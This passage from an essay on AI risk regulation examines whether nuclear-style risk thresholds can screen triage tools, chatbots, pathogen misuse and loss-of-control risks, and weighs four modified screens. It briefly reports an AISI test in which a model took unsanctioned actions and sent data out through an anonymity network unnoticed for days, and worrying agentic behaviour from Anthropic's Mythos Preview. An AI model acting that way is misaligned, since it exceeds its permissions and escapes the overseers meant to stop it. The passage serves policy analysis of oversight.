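Few people live within 10 miles of more than one nuclear plant, so the NRC can check each plant separately without missing much risk, at least for the people its objectives cover. A company that sells the triage tool to 1,000 hospitals would likewise expose 1,000 mostly different groups of patients.

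Most other AI systems reach the same public. One person may ask a chatbot about her medicine, apply for a job through another company's software and ride home in a car driven by a third company's model. Every developer adds to everyone's risk from a pathogen or a loss of control. The risk levels that Ziosi and colleagues report for British nuclear plants match HSE's but apply to each plant separately. If regulators applied them to each AI model in the same way, 100 "broadly acceptable" models could together bring a person's risk to the "unacceptable" level.

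Adding up the risks from separate models may overstate the total. Suppose five models each create a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an engineered epidemic. The total is close to 5 in 10,000 if each model would help a different group, but it may be only 1 in 10,000 if the same group could have used any of the five. *R-BED* gives these two totals as the general limits for risks that may overlap, and treats the sum as the safe figure when the overlap is unknown. A developer that checks only its own model will find a risk of 1 in 10,000 in either case.

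### Harms other than death

Deaths account for most of the serious harm possible in triage, but the average risk may not show which patients die. If one patient in 20 speaks no English and all the tool's fatal errors fall on that group, those patients face a risk of 1 in 100,000, which is 20 times the average. Other industries adjust for such differences. Koessler and colleagues mention that American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter thresholds near schools, hospitals and prisons.

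The chatbot can also cause harms other than death, which a threshold set as a share of the accidental death rate doesn't count. It might lead people to plead guilty to something they didn't do, or to give away their secrets. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) argues that for some uses of AI, such as predicting whether an offender will commit another crime, regulators should tolerate no remaining risk to fundamental rights. An agency that accepts an error rate for these predictions may be accepting that some people will go to prison because of a mistake.

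This premise is less of a problem for pathogens, because deaths are the main harm they cause. It fails badly for loss of control, which could leave everyone alive but unable to correct what an AI system does with their money, infrastructure or government. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for a single joint effort to build very advanced AI, suggests that such a project might set a lower tolerance for irreversible loss of control than for other risks. That makes sense because people can recover from many bad outcomes as long as they still control what happens next.

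### Time to change one's mind

A hospital can switch off a triage tool the same afternoon it finds a problem, and it can look for problems by checking a sample of the tool's rankings every month. Counting deaths won't reveal them, because a department with 50,000 patients a year would expect only one extra death every 40 years at the threshold.

A company can also correct a chatbot that it runs on its own computers, but at a billion conversations a day, a fault that lasts a week could hurt someone in any of 7 billion conversations. If the company has published the model for others to download, it cannot correct their copies. There may be even less warning of harm from a pathogen. Koessler and colleagues point out that developing a biological weapon may take several years, so an agency that looked only at the year after release might find no harm and end its review.

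In AISI's own test, a risk stayed dismissed after the reasons for dismissing it no longer held. Staff had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier, less capable models, and by their own account "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". The unsanctioned actions began on July 25 and went unnoticed until July 28, when AISI's security team saw data leaving through an anonymity network. AISI then stopped every run within an hour.

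Anthropic had a comparable experience with Mythos Preview, an earlier model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a 24-hour review before the company gave its staff wider use of the model as an agent. The most worrying behavior appeared only after that review, during monitored use inside the company. Reopening the case would be pointless if people could not stop the system.

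Only the triage tool meets all six conditions, and then only if the hospital does the work:

| Premise | Triage tool | Chatbot | Pathogen | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed people can be named | Yes | Roughly | Only as "everyone" | Only as "everyone" |
| Same harm has a background rate | Yes, in hospital records | Several, with different results | Only a poor one | No |
| Small probabilities can be estimated | Yes, in steps | Only if someone traces outcomes | No | No |
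| Sources fall on different people | Mostly | No | No | No |
| Death captures most of the harm | Mostly | Partly | Mostly | No |
| Case can be reopened in time | Yes | Usually, unless people have copies | Often not | No |

### Replies in defense of a screen

Regulators need some filter. Without one, a program that suggests recipes would get as much attention as one that designs proteins, and a hospital might wait years for a triage tool that could save lives. The filter need not be a share of background risk, since governments and developers already sort models by computing power and capability. They use these filters mainly to decide where to look first, and an agency can go back to a model it ranked low, whereas a share-of-risk screen would give the agency a reason to stop looking.

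Defenders also say that nuclear power was new when people began to discuss thresholds for it, for example at the OECD's meeting in Paris. But the NRC began with a two-year trial of its goals, and in 1990 it was still unwilling to base licensing decisions on them. This precedent supports writing AI thresholds down and testing them on past decisions, but it gives little support to giving them priority over other evidence from the start.

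The best reply is that an imprecise estimate can be good enough if it is far below the threshold. If the threshold is one in a million and the estimate is one in a billion, the estimate can be wrong by a factor of 100 without changing the decision. This works when something limits how wrong the estimate can be. For example, software that only reorders a list can do limited damage when a nurse reads every line. A general-purpose agent with internet access has no such limit, and a small risk estimate for it mostly reflects the situations its testers thought of. The NRC staff had a roughly 120-fold margin for spent fuel, but their result still depended on evacuating people in time.

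A modified screen might keep the advantages of a filter and avoid some of these failures. Four changes look promising, but each has a drawback.

### Severity before probability

An agency could assess how bad the worst plausible outcome is before assessing its probability, and dismiss a hazard as improbable only if the possible harm was limited. Engineers already classify failures by both severity and probability. *Affirmative safety* (2024) describes an international standard for electronic safety systems that calls a failure "incredible" when its probability is below 1 in 10 million a year, and an outcome "catastrophic" when it kills more than one person. AI would need more severity classes than that, because a crash that kills two people and an epidemic that kills a billion should not be in the same class. Kent made the same point about colliders when he scaled a radiation limit for about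 five people up to the whole world.

An agency might exempt a hazard that could kill at most 10 people a year if its probability is below 1 in 100,000, and one that could kill up to 10,000 if its probability is below 1 in 10 million. If a hazard could kill more than 10,000, no probability would be enough by itself, and the developer would have to show why the harm can't happen or install safeguards. The agency should count all deaths in a year, including those in separate incidents. Otherwise, the chatbot would fall into the lowest class because each incident would kill only one user.

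The drawback is that the screen may filter out very few models. Anyone can describe a way for a general-purpose model to contribute to a catastrophe, so nearly every such model would go in the top class. If 200 of them came out each year and a full review cost £1 million, the agency would need £200 million a year. It could require the scenario to be plausible, but judging plausibility still means estimating a probability, with less arithmetic and perhaps less honesty.

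### A shared risk budget

Because AI systems expose the same people to risk, an agency could cap their combined risk, as it might for any set of minor hazards, and divide the allowance equally among developers. If the agency allowed ten developers together to add 1 in 1 million to each person's yearly risk, each developer's share would be 1 in 10 million. If an eleventh developer arrived, each share would fall to 1 in 11 million.

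This addresses the fourth premise directly but worsens the problem with the third. By the 3/N rule, demonstrating a share ten times smaller takes ten times as many trials without a failure, so developers who could not show that a risk is below one in a million could not show that it is below one in 10 million either.

Someone would also have to allocate the shares of risk. Equal shares would treat a company with a thousand customers like one with a billion, while shares in proportion to users would favor companies that are already large. If the same attacker could have used any of ten models, adding up the models' risks could make the rules up to ten times stricter than necessary. A national agency can divide only its own country's risk budget, but an epidemic caused by a model built abroad would still reach its citizens. The cap would be most valuable for pathogens and loss of control, but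 it would also be hardest to enforce for those risks.

### A margin for flawed arguments

An agency could also require that the risk stay below the threshold after allowing for mistakes. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests comparing the threshold with the upper end of the confidence interval instead of the average. This accounts for random variation in the tests, but not for the possibility that they measured the wrong thing. To account for that possibility, the agency can use the formula that Ord and colleagues applied to colliders.

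Suppose the threshold is 1 in 100,000 and the upper end of the developer's estimate is 5 in a million, which passes. The agency thinks there is a 1% chance that the safety argument has a serious flaw, and that the risk would then be 1 in 1,000. This adds 1 in 100,000:

5 in a million + (1% × 1 in 1,000) ≈ 15 in a million

The system now fails the screen. An independent check that halved the chance of a flaw to 0.5% would lower the total risk to 1 in 100,000, exactly at the threshold, so the rule creates an incentive for outside review.

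A common flaw is to assume that safeguards fail independently. A developer might have a model that refuses 99% of dangerous requests and a filter that, in ordinary testing, catches 99% of those the model doesn't refuse, and claim that only 1 request in 10,000 succeeds. But a request in an obscure language might get past both. *R-BED* advises against assuming independence without evidence. If each safeguard fails on 1% of all requests and nobody knows how the failures overlap, the chance that both fail could be as high as 1 in 100.

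As with the colliders, someone has to guess both the chance of a flaw and the risk if there is one, and an agency that dislikes a developer can guess high. For the most advanced systems, the margin might amount to a ban. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* acknowledges that complete safety arguments are not yet possible for models much more advanced than today's, and may not be possible before such models are trained. Some people would welcome a ban, but they should argue for it openly rather than hide it in a correction for error.

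### Dismissals that expire

Finally, an agency could dismiss a hazard temporarily or under stated conditions. The dismissal would lapse if the developer gave the model new tools, a test showed a jump in ability, or the number of users grew tenfold. The Institute for Security and Technology wants a similar approach for advanced models, with staged release, continuous monitoring and repeated authorization. Such a rule would have made AISI reconsider open internet access before it tested Mythos 5.

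There is also a statistical reason for expiry. If a developer changes its model after three million clean trials, those trials count only as far as the new model behaves like the old one. Li and colleagues' bound also assumes that the system and its tasks stay the same. A developer that updated its model every month and started again each time would need 36 million clean trials a year to keep showing a rate below one in a million.

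That would bring back most of the work that a screen is supposed to save. It would also remove the predictability that NRC commissioners valued in their own screen. A hospital that buys a triage tool, for example, wants to know that it can still use the tool next year. Developers would have a reason to split a large change into several small ones, each just below the trigger. Checking every system yearly, regardless of what the developer has changed, would limit this, but it would mean reviewing many systems that are no different.

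Letting the dismissal of a risk expire suits the triage tool and a chatbot that its owner can still correct, because their harms build up slowly enough for a later review to help. It offers much less protection against a pathogen, because someone may already have the instructions for making it by the time the dismissal expires.
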